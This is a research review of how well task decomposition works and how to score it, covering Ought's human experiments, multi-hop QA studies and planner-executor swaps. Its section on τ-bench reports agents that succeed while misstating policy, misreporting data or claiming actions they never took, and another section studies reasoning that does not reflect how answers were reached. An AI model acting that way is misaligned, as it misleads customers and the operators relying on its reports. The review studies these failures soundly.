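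Ought pointed out that such a tree can carry out any algorithm, so people can fail to solve a problem this way because they could not find the right procedure through short tasks. A run can also fail because someone misreads a text or the session ends too soon, so the experiments do not test planning alone.

### Mosaic and Relay

Mosaic was a web app for building question trees. In late 2018, Ought used it in seven one-hour sessions, each with 7–10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

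The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to a lack of time, because a question that takes one person 5–10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, which is as long as a session or longer. The team still thought participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time.

Ought released the trees and the participants' notes on strategy, but nobody published grades for the subquestions. Ought judged a tree mainly by whether it produced an answer, and an unfinished tree is not evidence of a bad split. To save time, the team also added "oracles", participants with full information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works. An oracle is close to a perfect executor, so comparing trees with and without oracles would have been a swap experiment, but the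 update reports no such comparison.

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment that passed each problem along a chain of people instead of splitting it into a tree of subproblems. Between September and November 2018, each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed the notes and code to someone new. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that checks answers automatically. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

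Most problems got little work, so four out of 40 is less damning than it looks. An earlier count by Ought gives 281 turns in total, an average of about 70 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five turns. One player working alone would have needed 20–90 minutes per problem. Many chains therefore stopped before a competent programmer could have finished, even with no time lost on handovers.

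The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but an executor wrote one wrong line of code that survived to the end because nobody could find it within the ten-minute limit. A 13-turn chain produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001. The website counts both as failures, though neither looks like a failure of planning.

The best evidence about how the problems were split is a comment one player posted under Goldhaber and Evans's report. On some problems, the player opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. Progress was best when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the full problem. This is one person's recollection, and nobody rated the subtasks systematically.

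Goldhaber, who led the project, wrote in the same discussion that the groups' difficulties could have come from the problems, the teams or the software. Ought noted that some players could not have solved these problems alone either. Having similar players attempt the same problems alone would have shown how much of the failure rate came from dividing the work.

### From producing answers to judging them

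In March 2019 Ought stopped dividing up the work of producing answers and began dividing up the work of evaluating them. Its *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with a grammar exercise. Before the change, participants would have divided up the job of listing the nouns in a sentence. Afterwards, they would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer when asked which nouns the sentence contains.

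There were four reasons to have people judge answers instead of producing them. First, if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability out of small tasks. Second, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Third, producing answers to interesting questions required enormous trees of small tasks. Fourth, a judgement that one answer is better than another can serve as a reward in training, whereas a demonstration only provides something to copy.

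In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One answered honestly and the other tried to make a wrong answer look right, though neither could invent quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which started a new round where a different judge had to choose the honest answer from two.

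This design could have separated the causes that Mosaic and Relay mixed together. The experimenters know which expert is honest, so they know the right choice at every level of the tree. If all the lower judges chose correctly and the top judge still chose the wrong answer, the problem would be the questions or the top judge's reasoning. But Ought published no success rates by level, only the conclusion that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

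The trees were again too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without reaching an answer. To finish more trees, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers elsewhere. Play also failed to produce the good questioning strategies the team had hoped for. Many of the strategies participants tried suited only the rules of the game or music reviews.

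Ought did score decompositions in a side project, but a language model had written them. The team trained GPT-2 to split up estimation questions, such as how many cells an adult frog has. The human decomposition was to find the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, but a sensible alternative, such as dividing the frog's weight by a cell's weight, would also count as a miss.

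### Judging an argument one step at a time

The last of these experiments came closest to grading the split itself. Ought (2020) tested whether people could tell true claims about a film review from false ones when each person saw only one step of the argument. It worked as follows:

1. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false.
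2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined each step.
3. Judges who had not seen the review each rated a single step from 0% to 100%. Some rated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotes. Others rated how likely the main claim was, assuming that all its subclaims were true.
4. At least four judges rated each step. The researchers took a chosen percentile of the ratings and compared it with a threshold. They accepted the claim only if every step passed.

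For example, the 25th percentile of the ratings 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, so a step with those ratings would fail a 50% threshold.

The rating of the main claim in step 3 is a decomposition score. Judges had to say whether the subclaims, if true, would be enough to settle the claim, and they did not know whether the claim was true. This is close to the definition of a sound split. The published error rates combine this step with the others, so they don't show how well people judged soundness.

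The researchers compared these trees with two simpler conditions, one in which judges saw only the claim and one in which they also saw quotes for and against it. The researchers built 51 trees and collected 2,722 ratings, but two trees had too few ratings for the full analysis.

| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
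| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The goal was to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The figures are also biased upward, because Ought chose the best percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the results.

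For the trees with subclaims, the best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile of a handful of ratings is practically the lowest rating, and each tree had about 32 ratings, so a single sceptical judge could cause a true claim to be rejected. Accuracy fell to 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%.

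When every step must pass, a sound argument is less likely to survive the more steps it has, as in the product formula for recursive decomposition. If each of four steps passed 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 52% of sound arguments would survive. Larger trees would need much more reliable judgements of each step, but these judges disagreed widely. They also tended to believe the steps they saw, with average ratings above 50% for most steps, including those that supported false claims.

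Adding subclaims made no clear difference. The gap between 65% and 69% is about two claims, and some judges in the last row could read up to 600 characters, while judges who saw only the claim and quotes could read up to 400. Ought also warns that its own employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and were told to pick claims that suited trees of this size.

### Why false claims passed

For a closer look at the mistakes, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They list nine false claims that passed and 12 true ones that failed. (The precision they report for these settings implies eight false claims, not nine.)

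In eight of the nine cases, judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both could be true without the reviewer being glad that the politics in particular had spread, and in fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges were supposed to notice that the subclaims did not establish the claim, but they missed it. The second expert could not explain what was missing, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

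Other false claims passed because the judges lacked context. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom is a college graduate, but the evidence for this was too scattered through the review to fit into a short rebuttal. A judge could reason well from the quotes and still reach the wrong answer. Ought found ambiguous or figurative evidence of this kind in three of the nine cases.

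Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. Some had chosen claims that were not clearly true, and some had written subclaims that were too specific. In six cases the evidence was indirect, as when a review conveys that a film is good by describing its scenes at length. A few quotes cannot reproduce that effect, though a larger tree might.

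Researchers could therefore trace some failures in this experiment, but only because they went back and read every misclassified tree. They could assign several causes to the same tree, and seven of the nine false positives appear under both "missing evidence" and "complex steps". They report no second reading by anyone outside the team.

### Answering subquestions without the original question

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) ran a smaller test with a clearer result in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*. Their system, DecompRC, splits questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They replaced its reading model with people to see how well such splits could work with better readers.

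The test used 50 "bridging" questions, in which the answer to one subquestion fills a gap in the next. For example, to find out which team a tournament's best player belongs to, someone first has to identify the player. Annotators had already split the questions by marking phrases in them. The people answering saw the subquestions but not the original question, and had to either answer each subquestion without combining information from different paragraphs or mark it as impossible.

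Their answers scored 72.7 on F1, the measure of word overlap. Min and colleagues sorted the 15 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| First subquestion has several correct answers | 3 |
| Subquestions omit information | 2 |
| A subquestion requires several paragraphs | 2 |
| Mistake by the person answering | 3 |
| Answer only partly matches the reference | 3 |
| Reference answer is wrong | 1 |
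| Confusing question | 1 |

The first three rows cover faults in the split, which account for seven failures, or 14% of the 50 questions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%. One of the seven questions asked which animal races for a national title as part of a certain kind of college football game. The first subquestion asked only which game it was. Several games fitted, and the person answering had no way to know that the right one involved an animal race.

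Hiding the original question exposes this fault. Someone who could see the question would look for the game with the race and correct the faulty split without noticing, much as the merging step in recursive decomposition can ignore a broken subproblem. Researchers can set up the same test with language models by giving each subquestion a separate context.

Replacing parts of the system gave similar results. On a sample of 50 bridging questions, DecompRC scored 70.4 with the annotators' splits, so replacing its reading model with people gained about two points, or roughly one question. The comparison is inexact because DecompRC could also choose between ways of splitting a question after seeing the answers. Replacing the planner made more difference when the planner was weak. A planner trained on 200 example splits scored 65.4, one trained on 400 scored 69.4, and subquestions that people wrote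 freely scored 70.8.

The analysis covers only failures, so it did not record the fault when a first subquestion had several correct answers and the person happened to give the intended one. The 14% therefore includes only faulty splits that caused failures, and the overall share of faulty splits may be higher.

### Scoring a split by the repairs it makes possible

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured how useful decompositions were to programmers rather than whether they were sound. They took faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests and had a language model reorganise each one into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. Programmers then tried to repair the reorganised programs.

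The score for a decomposition, which they call its assistive value, depends on how quickly and how fully people repair the program. If *e*(*t*) is the share of test cases that the program passes after *t* minutes of work, and *T* is the time allowed, the assistive value is

*η* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *e*(*t*) d*t*.

Suppose a program initially passes 40% of its tests and a programmer has an hour to repair it. If one decomposition leads to a complete repair after 20 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. If another leads to the same repair after 50 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 50 + 1 × 10 = 30. A final-answer score would rate the two decompositions equally.

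Wen and colleagues collected such scores, along with programmers' comments on what had helped, and used a few examples to prompt models to criticise, revise and rank new decompositions. They checked that each reorganised program gave the same outputs as the original on the tests, so the bugs stayed in place and the main change was how the program was divided.

Thirty programmers spent 177 hours on the study, and the final test used 30 problems.

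| Programs fully repaired | Original program | Decomposed program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Non-experts with a decomposed program did slightly better than experts without one. They also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass 68% of their tests. The gains came mostly from hard problems.

The most important result for scoring came from a side test in which the researchers showed people pairs of decompositions and asked which they preferred, without having them repair anything. Their preferences agreed with the measured assistive values 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked the decomposition with the higher measured value 66.7% of the time, and 78.1% after seeing examples of real repairs. It could not have predicted the values so well if they were mostly noise, so people were apparently poor at judging from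 reading alone which decomposition would help them.

This is a reason for caution about rating decompositions by how sensible they look, though it doesn't show that people are equally bad at judging soundness. The setting also differs from Ought's. The planner divided an existing solution, and each programmer could read all of it, so the study did not test whether people can work with only a fragment.

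### Do real problems divide this way?

Critics of factored cognition doubt that success on small tasks would carry over to important ones, and their main evidence comes from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract has to achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who is also a legal expert will usually get a better contract than the two of them working together. A product designer who can program has a similar advantage over a designer and an engineer who must explain things to each other. Companies still haven't solved this problem, even though they could make a lot of money by doing so.

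The critics add that in engineering, the solution to a fault in one part often lies in another. A problem with a laser may be solved by changing an algorithm, or by discovering that the customer never needed the original specification. Somebody has to understand both sides to see this. Ten people can design a better product than one, but only if they talk until their knowledge overlaps, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would get nowhere. Some work divides well, as assembly lines and markets show, but the critics argue that a plan that relies on splitting everything can fail because of one subproblem that nobody can split.

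Defenders reply that companies are a poor model for a tree made of copies of one AI system. The copies would share a goal, so they would have no reason to compete for credit. A way of working together that is too expensive to teach to every employee would need to be worked out only once for the copies. The critics accept that it would need to be worked out only once, but want to see such a method tested on people first. They find the argument about shared goals less convincing, because small start-ups whose staff all want the same thing still struggle to coordinate. Much of the difficulty is finding out what other people know and how much work a request will create for them.

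Both sides cite Ought's experiments, which settle little. Critics would expect Relay's low success rate, but the players were new to the task and most chains were short. Defenders say that Ought deliberately chose hard cases and never expected small groups to solve them without automation. Ought did single out problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook as particularly challenging, because a reader would normally have spent weeks learning the concepts first. But if failure on such a problem would not count against factored cognition, the experiments could only have supported it.

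The researcher Wei Dai commented on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the results "do not seem very conclusive" and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. Ought had stopped working on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and moved on to building Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

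## How often do correct answers hide bad decompositions?

Direct measurements are scarce. Most researchers have instead counted correct final answers that came with a wrong sub-answer, and the rates they report range from about 3% to about 60%.

The true rate of hidden bad decompositions could be higher or lower than the rate of wrong sub-answers. It could be lower because an executor can answer a sound subquestion incorrectly, and higher because an executor can answer every part of a faulty decomposition correctly.

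### How a faulty split can end in a right answer

Take the earlier case where Director A lived from 1900 to 1980 and Director B from 1920 to 1990, and the planner asks only for the death years. They point to B, but the system can still name A, the right answer, in at least four ways:

- The executor already knows more than the planner asked for. It replies that A died in 1980 at the age of 80, and it gives B's age too.
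- The aggregator ignores the two years and solves the task afresh, as RDD's merging step sometimes did.
- Errors cancel out, as when an executor also misreports B's death year.
- The aggregator sees that the years do not settle the question and makes a lucky guess.

A shortcut in the question can also give the answer away, as the death years do when B lived from 1910 to 1970.

Agents can also recover from a bad decomposition during a run. *FinHopper* (2026), a test of financial agents, reports that successful agents notice implausible intermediate results and correct course. Others ignore the plan they declared.

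When a bad decomposition still produces a correct answer, the reason affects whether the system will succeed again. Lucky guesses and errors that cancel out will not recur reliably, and a shortcut works only on questions that allow it. A model that answers from memory may do well on every public test but fail on questions about private or recent information.

### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

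The earliest of these measurements concern systems that are now obsolete. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) used 1,000 two-step questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. A program split each question in two, and people checked and corrected the subquestions and their answers. Three systems then answered each original question and its subquestions separately.

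In the paper's example, the system is asked what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. It correctly answers 1999, but when asked which film this was, it names *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It may have found the year by looking for a date near the words "Guns N' Roses".

When the three systems got the whole question right, they missed at least one subquestion 49.8–60.4% of the time. With looser matching, which accepts "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013", the range was 38–49%.

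Shortcuts explain only part of this. The second subquestion is worded differently from the whole question but has the same answer. Under exact matching, the systems still missed it in 16–30% of the cases where they had answered the whole question correctly.

*Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a model that misses a step still gets the whole question right. It tested UnifiedQA, which answered from memory, and RAG, which received passages containing the answers. When only the second of the two subquestions was right, UnifiedQA still answered the whole question correctly 46% of the time and RAG 75%. When both subquestions were right, the figures were 85% and 88%.

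These are success rates after a failed step. To find the share of right answers that hide a failed step, we also need to know how often steps fail. For some questions, the published figures are enough to set a minimum. On one type of question, RAG got 25.1% of first subquestions right but 66.5% of whole questions, so at least 62% of its right answers must have come with a wrong first sub-answer. One question of this type asks which team Reggie Bush played for in 2011 that had also won Super Bowl XLIV. The first subquestion asks for all his teams that year, and the reference answer lists the Miami Dolphins and the New Orleans Saints. A model that lists only the Saints can still answer the whole question, so many of these "wrong" sub-answers may have been merely incomplete.

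In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) read 20 correct answers from GPT-4 and found that about four had wrong sub-answers. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The researchers tried to stop models from answering from memory. They had a language model change the names and other key details in 300 Wikipedia passages, then paraphrased the text by translating it into Chinese and back. A language model wrote questions and subquestions about the new passages, and people checked them.

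Results from the larger test of 300 two-step questions imply that 18% of GPT-4's right answers came with a wrong sub-answer, compared with 16% for o1-preview and 57% for GPT-3.5. Memory seems to help on ordinary tests. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 answered 71% of questions correctly with the original HotpotQA passages and 63% with rewritten ones, although rewriting may also have made the passages harder to follow.

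The lowest rate comes from an arithmetic task. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, gave Llama-3-8B two random whole numbers below 100,000, *x* and *y*, and asked for 3*x*, 2*y* and 3*x* + 2*y*. The model got 3*x* right 80% of the time, 2*y* 98% and the sum 42%. In 1.2% of all samples, the sum was right but an intermediate result was wrong, which is about 3% of the right sums.

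*ProcessBench* (2024) covers longer mathematical solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an erroneous step on the school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

| Study | What it graded | Right answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, three older systems | Sub-answers, with each subquestion asked separately | 50–60% |
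| Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Sub-answers | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 | Sub-answers | 18% |
| Ton and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Intermediate results | 3% |
| *ProcessBench*, easiest to hardest set | Steps in a written solution | 3.5–52% |

None of these studies graded a planner's subquestions. Tang and Wu and their colleagues used subquestions that people had already checked, and Jiang and colleagues did the same for part of their data. In the arithmetic test, the prompt specified the steps.

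### Why the rates differ

The biggest difference between the tasks is whether a model can still get the right answer after a wrong step. In the arithmetic test, at least 20% of samples had a wrong intermediate result, so the sum was right after such an error at most 6% of the time. If 3*x* is wrong, the model can only get the right sum by recalculating it or making a second error that exactly offsets the first. In question answering, a model can find a year or a stadium without identifying the film or team in between.

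How often correct answers hide errors also depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. On the same CofCA questions, GPT-3.5's correct answers hid errors three times as often as GPT-4's. The *ProcessBench* rates rise with difficulty, perhaps partly because longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake that does not affect the result.

Some of the variation comes from the marking. Exact matching counts "Messi" as wrong when the reference is "Lionel Messi". Automatic checkers can also be unreliable. The checker in *StepGap* (2026) flagged a step as lacking evidence in 12 of 13 right answers and in 56 of 69 wrong answers, a slightly lower proportion. A flag therefore did little to separate well-founded answers from lucky ones. The high rate among right answers doesn't show that most of them were lucky, because a step without retrieved evidence can still be true.

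*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) comes closer to judging the split itself. It compares the number of steps a model takes with the number in a reference, and has a category for right answers reached through steps that are correct but too few. The death-year split falls into this category when the dates happen to make its answer right. So does asking for each director's age at death, a sound plan that takes two lookups instead of four. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) notes that the number of steps assigned to each of its test questions is a design label, not a proven minimum. A plan with a missing step is therefore worth inspecting, but it may not be faulty.

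### Recent agents that succeed the wrong way

The best recent figures for agents concern their conduct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They looked for "corrupt successes", in which the agent completed the task but broke at least one of six requirements: to follow company policy, describe it accurately, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

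In both settings, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt. The figures were 56% in the shop and 38% at the airline for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and 76% and 78% for Mistral-Large-3. Mistral completed more of the shop tasks than Kimi, 68% to 61%, but Kimi completed more of them cleanly, 27% to 16%.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94–95% of them. They report no similar check of the successes it cleared, so it may have missed some violations.

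These rates don't measure bad planning either, because an agent can follow a good plan and still misquote the refund rules. Among GPT-5's airline violations, 35% were breaches of policy, which might reflect a bad plan, but 30% were false statements about policy. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their audit cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour, and many hidden bad decompositions would take that form.

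Some successes were accidental. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. Some of those runs still counted as successes.

*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), another recent study with explicit subquestions, tested models on questions where they had to use a changed or newly supplied fact. With one changed fact, its system with GPT-4o got 78.3% of final answers right but only 59.2% of the steps. If all questions had the same number of steps, and right answers always rested on right steps, the step score would be at least as high as the answer score. With equal step counts, the gap means that at least 24% of the right answers came with a wrong step. With Qwen2-7B, the scores were 73.3% and 35.6%, which gives a minimum of about half. These minimums are rough because questions vary in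 their number of steps.

Xu, Hao and colleagues also list faults in the decomposition. The most common, at 42.3%, was answering without splitting the question, and failing to write the next subquestion made up another 28.6%. They do not report how many of these runs ended in a right answer, which is the number needed here.

### Answering each subquestion in a fresh context

Min and colleagues hid the original question from the people who answered the subquestions. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, did the same with a language model, in a method called factored decomposition:

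1. The model reads the question and lists subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. It answers each subquestion that is ready in a new context, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions.
3. It updates the list by putting those answers into the remaining subquestions, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It answers the original question using the collected subquestions and answers.

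The researchers compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with a version that writes and answers all its subquestions in one context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now old.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
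| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last two rows test faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. To plant mistakes, the researchers had the model corrupt one step, regenerate the later steps and answer again. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably did not rely much on the written steps.

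Answering each subquestion in a fresh context made the final answers more dependent on the steps but lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought. Some of that loss may reveal faults in the planning. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. With everything in one context, the executor could have filled the gap and hidden the fault.

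Even with fresh contexts, two-thirds of answers did not change after a planted mistake. Many questions had only two options, so a wrong step could still lead to the same choice. The final step also includes the original question, so the model can ignore the sub-answers and solve the task itself. A stricter design would have the planner write the rule for combining the sub-answers in advance and have a program apply it.

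Giving executors fresh contexts does not expose shortcuts like the death-year split, which can produce the right answer without the executors' help when the dates happen to line up. To catch this shortcut, a tester would have to change the facts, much as the CofCA passages do, and check whether the same subquestions still lead to the right answer.

### Measuring what each step adds

Ton and colleagues propose scoring each step by how much it helps someone predict the right answer. Let *Y* be the right final answer and *X*<sub>j</sub> the reasoning up to and including step *j*. The information gain of step *j* is

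E[log *p*(*Y* | *X*<sub>j</sub>)] − E[log *p*(*Y* | *X*<sub>j−1</sub>)],

where *p* is the probability of the right answer given the reasoning so far and E is the average over many questions. To estimate *p*, the researchers train a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the right answer from unfinished reasoning. Leaving out the averages gives a score for a step in a single run.

Suppose that each director is equally likely to have lived longer, and that the one who died later lived longer in 70% of pairs. Before any lookup, the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. The death years raise this to 0.7 when they point the right way, a gain of ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. When they point the wrong way, the probability falls to 0.3, a gain of ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. The average gain is

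0.7 × 0.34 − 0.3 × 0.51 ≈ 0.08.

Going from 0.5 to certainty would gain ln 2, or 0.69. The death years therefore supply only about 12% of the information needed, even though the shortcut gets 70% of answers right. Adding the birth years supplies the rest.

The faulty split shows up in the average gain but not in a single lucky run, where the gain of 0.34 looks good. The measure also does not separate planning from execution, since a misreported birth year lowers the gain of a well-chosen lookup. It requires a set of questions with known answers.

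In the arithmetic test, the sum was the weak step and correctly received the lowest average gain, 0.027, compared with 0.67 for 3*x* and 0.24 for 2*y*. However, *x* and *y* already determine the answer, so a perfect supervisor would predict it from the start and no step would add anything. The scores therefore depend partly on what the supervisor cannot compute itself, so a stronger supervisor could produce different ones.

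The researchers also tested the measure on mathematical solutions with human-labelled steps. Correct steps had an average gain of 0.168 and incorrect ones 0.058. Classifying individual steps by their gain caught 84% of the incorrect ones but also flagged 37% of the correct ones. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, only about one in ten fully correct five-step solutions would have no steps flagged.

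## When is a good decomposition blamed for someone else's failure?

When a run fails, a sound decomposition can be blamed for another agent's mistake. Developers mainly look for the cause of failures through swap experiments, which compare success rates over many tasks, and failure attribution, which examines one failed run at a time.

### Swapping planners and executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 pairings of planner and executor on 84 tasks in banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging app Slack. A program checked each result, for example whether the right payment had gone to the right account. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed over five runs.

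| Planner | Completed with each executor (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5: 68.1; GPT-5-mini: 69.4; GPT-5-nano: 72.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini: 70.2; GPT-5-nano: 71.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini: 48.7; GPT-5-nano: 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro: 64.2; 2.5 Flash: 69.0; 2.0 Flash: 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash: 64.4; 2.0 Flash: 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash: 33.8; 2.0 Flash: 29.6 |
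| Claude Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4: 80.6; Sonnet 3.7: 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4: 84.9; Sonnet 3.7: 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 3.7: 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | R1: 79.0; V3: 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | R1: 78.1; V3: 76.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor, and that a stronger executor cannot make up for a weak planner. A fair test needs results for all four planner-executor combinations of two models, and only three pairs of models have all four. The next table gives the percentage points lost in each swap, with gains shown as negative numbers.

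| Points lost by using | GPT-5-nano for GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash for 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker planner, with the stronger executor | 21.5 | 30.6 | 0.8 |
| The weaker planner, with the weaker executor | 14.1 | 11.2 | −1.2 |
| The weaker executor, with the stronger planner | −1.6 | 23.5 | 4.0 |
| The weaker executor, with the weaker planner | −9.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

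The planner mattered more for the GPT and Gemini pairs. For DeepSeek, the executor appears to have mattered more, although differences this small are within the margins of error.

The Gemini results also show that the executor's effect depends strongly on the planner. Using the weaker executor lowered the score by 23.5 points with the better planner but only 4.2 with the worse one. An engineer who tested both executors with the worse planner would conclude that the choice of executor hardly matters, which would not hold with a better planner. With GPT-5-nano as planner, the stronger executor scored 9 points lower than the weaker one. Perhaps it followed bad plans more faithfully, but the experiment does not test this.

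Even a large planner effect may come from something other than the decomposition. PEAR's planner chooses the tool for each step and fills in details such as the amount of a payment, and the executor is instructed to follow the steps exactly. The planner therefore makes many of the mistakes that an executor would make in another system. The planner can also revise its plan after seeing results. When Dong and colleagues allowed more rounds of planning, the score for GPT-5 with a GPT-5-mini executor rose from 69% to 85%. In that longer test, the pair scored 70% when neither agent could see a record of earlier rounds and 87% when only the planner could. A weak planner may be bad at splitting tasks, choosing tools or revising its plan, and the swap measures all of these together.

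*ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier experiment that swapped executors. The executor tries the whole task first, and the planner splits it only if the executor reports failure, with the same procedure then applied to each subtask. On household chores from ALFWorld, a GPT-3.5 executor succeeded 38.4% of the time alone and 58.3% with a GPT-3.5 planner. The same planner raised a Llama-2-70B executor's success rate from 20.4% to 43.3%.

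Replacing the executor therefore lowered the score by 15 points, but nobody tried Llama as the planner for a GPT-3.5 executor, so we can't tell from these figures which role matters more. The plans also changed with the executor, because its failures trigger the planning and a weaker executor therefore leads to more splitting. The planner's apparent value also depended on the executor's prompt. When the prompt contained examples of basic skills only, adding the planner raised GPT-3.5 from 3.3% to 41.7%, a gain of 38 points instead of 20.

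"The planner matters more" is therefore a statement about particular models in a particular division of labour.

### Two definitions of the decisive error

A swap experiment gives an average over many tasks. To explain a single failure, someone has to decide which step caused it, and researchers define that step in two ways.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a correction test. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later steps adjust. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is a decisive error. If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest counts as the cause. Write *Z* = 1 for a failed run and *Z* = 0 for a successful one, and let *τ*<sub>t</sub> be the run *τ* with the mistake at step *t* corrected. The cause is then step

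*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sub>t</sub>) = 0 }.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use an inevitability test for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the first step after which the run can no longer succeed:

*t*\* = min { *t* : every possible continuation after step *t* fails }.

Under an additional rule, if a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it.

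The two tests can give different answers for the same run. Suppose again that Director A lived from 1900 to 1980 and Director B from 1910 to 1970, and that another person shares A's name. This invented run ends with the wrong director:

| Step | What happens | Would correcting it save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Requests all four years but does not say which "Director A" it means | Yes | Yes |
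| 2. Executor | Gives 1930, the namesake's birth year | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Executor | Gives the other three years correctly | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 4. Verifier | Should check each date against a second source, but approves them all unchecked | Yes | No |
| 5. Aggregator | Correctly computes 50 and 60 years, and names B | Nothing to correct | No |

The planner caused the failure under the correction test, because step 1 is the earliest mistake whose repair would have saved the run. An annotator who considered the planner's request clear enough would choose the executor instead. Under the inevitability test, the verifier caused the failure. Yet the four subquestions are the right ones, and answering them correctly settles the original question.

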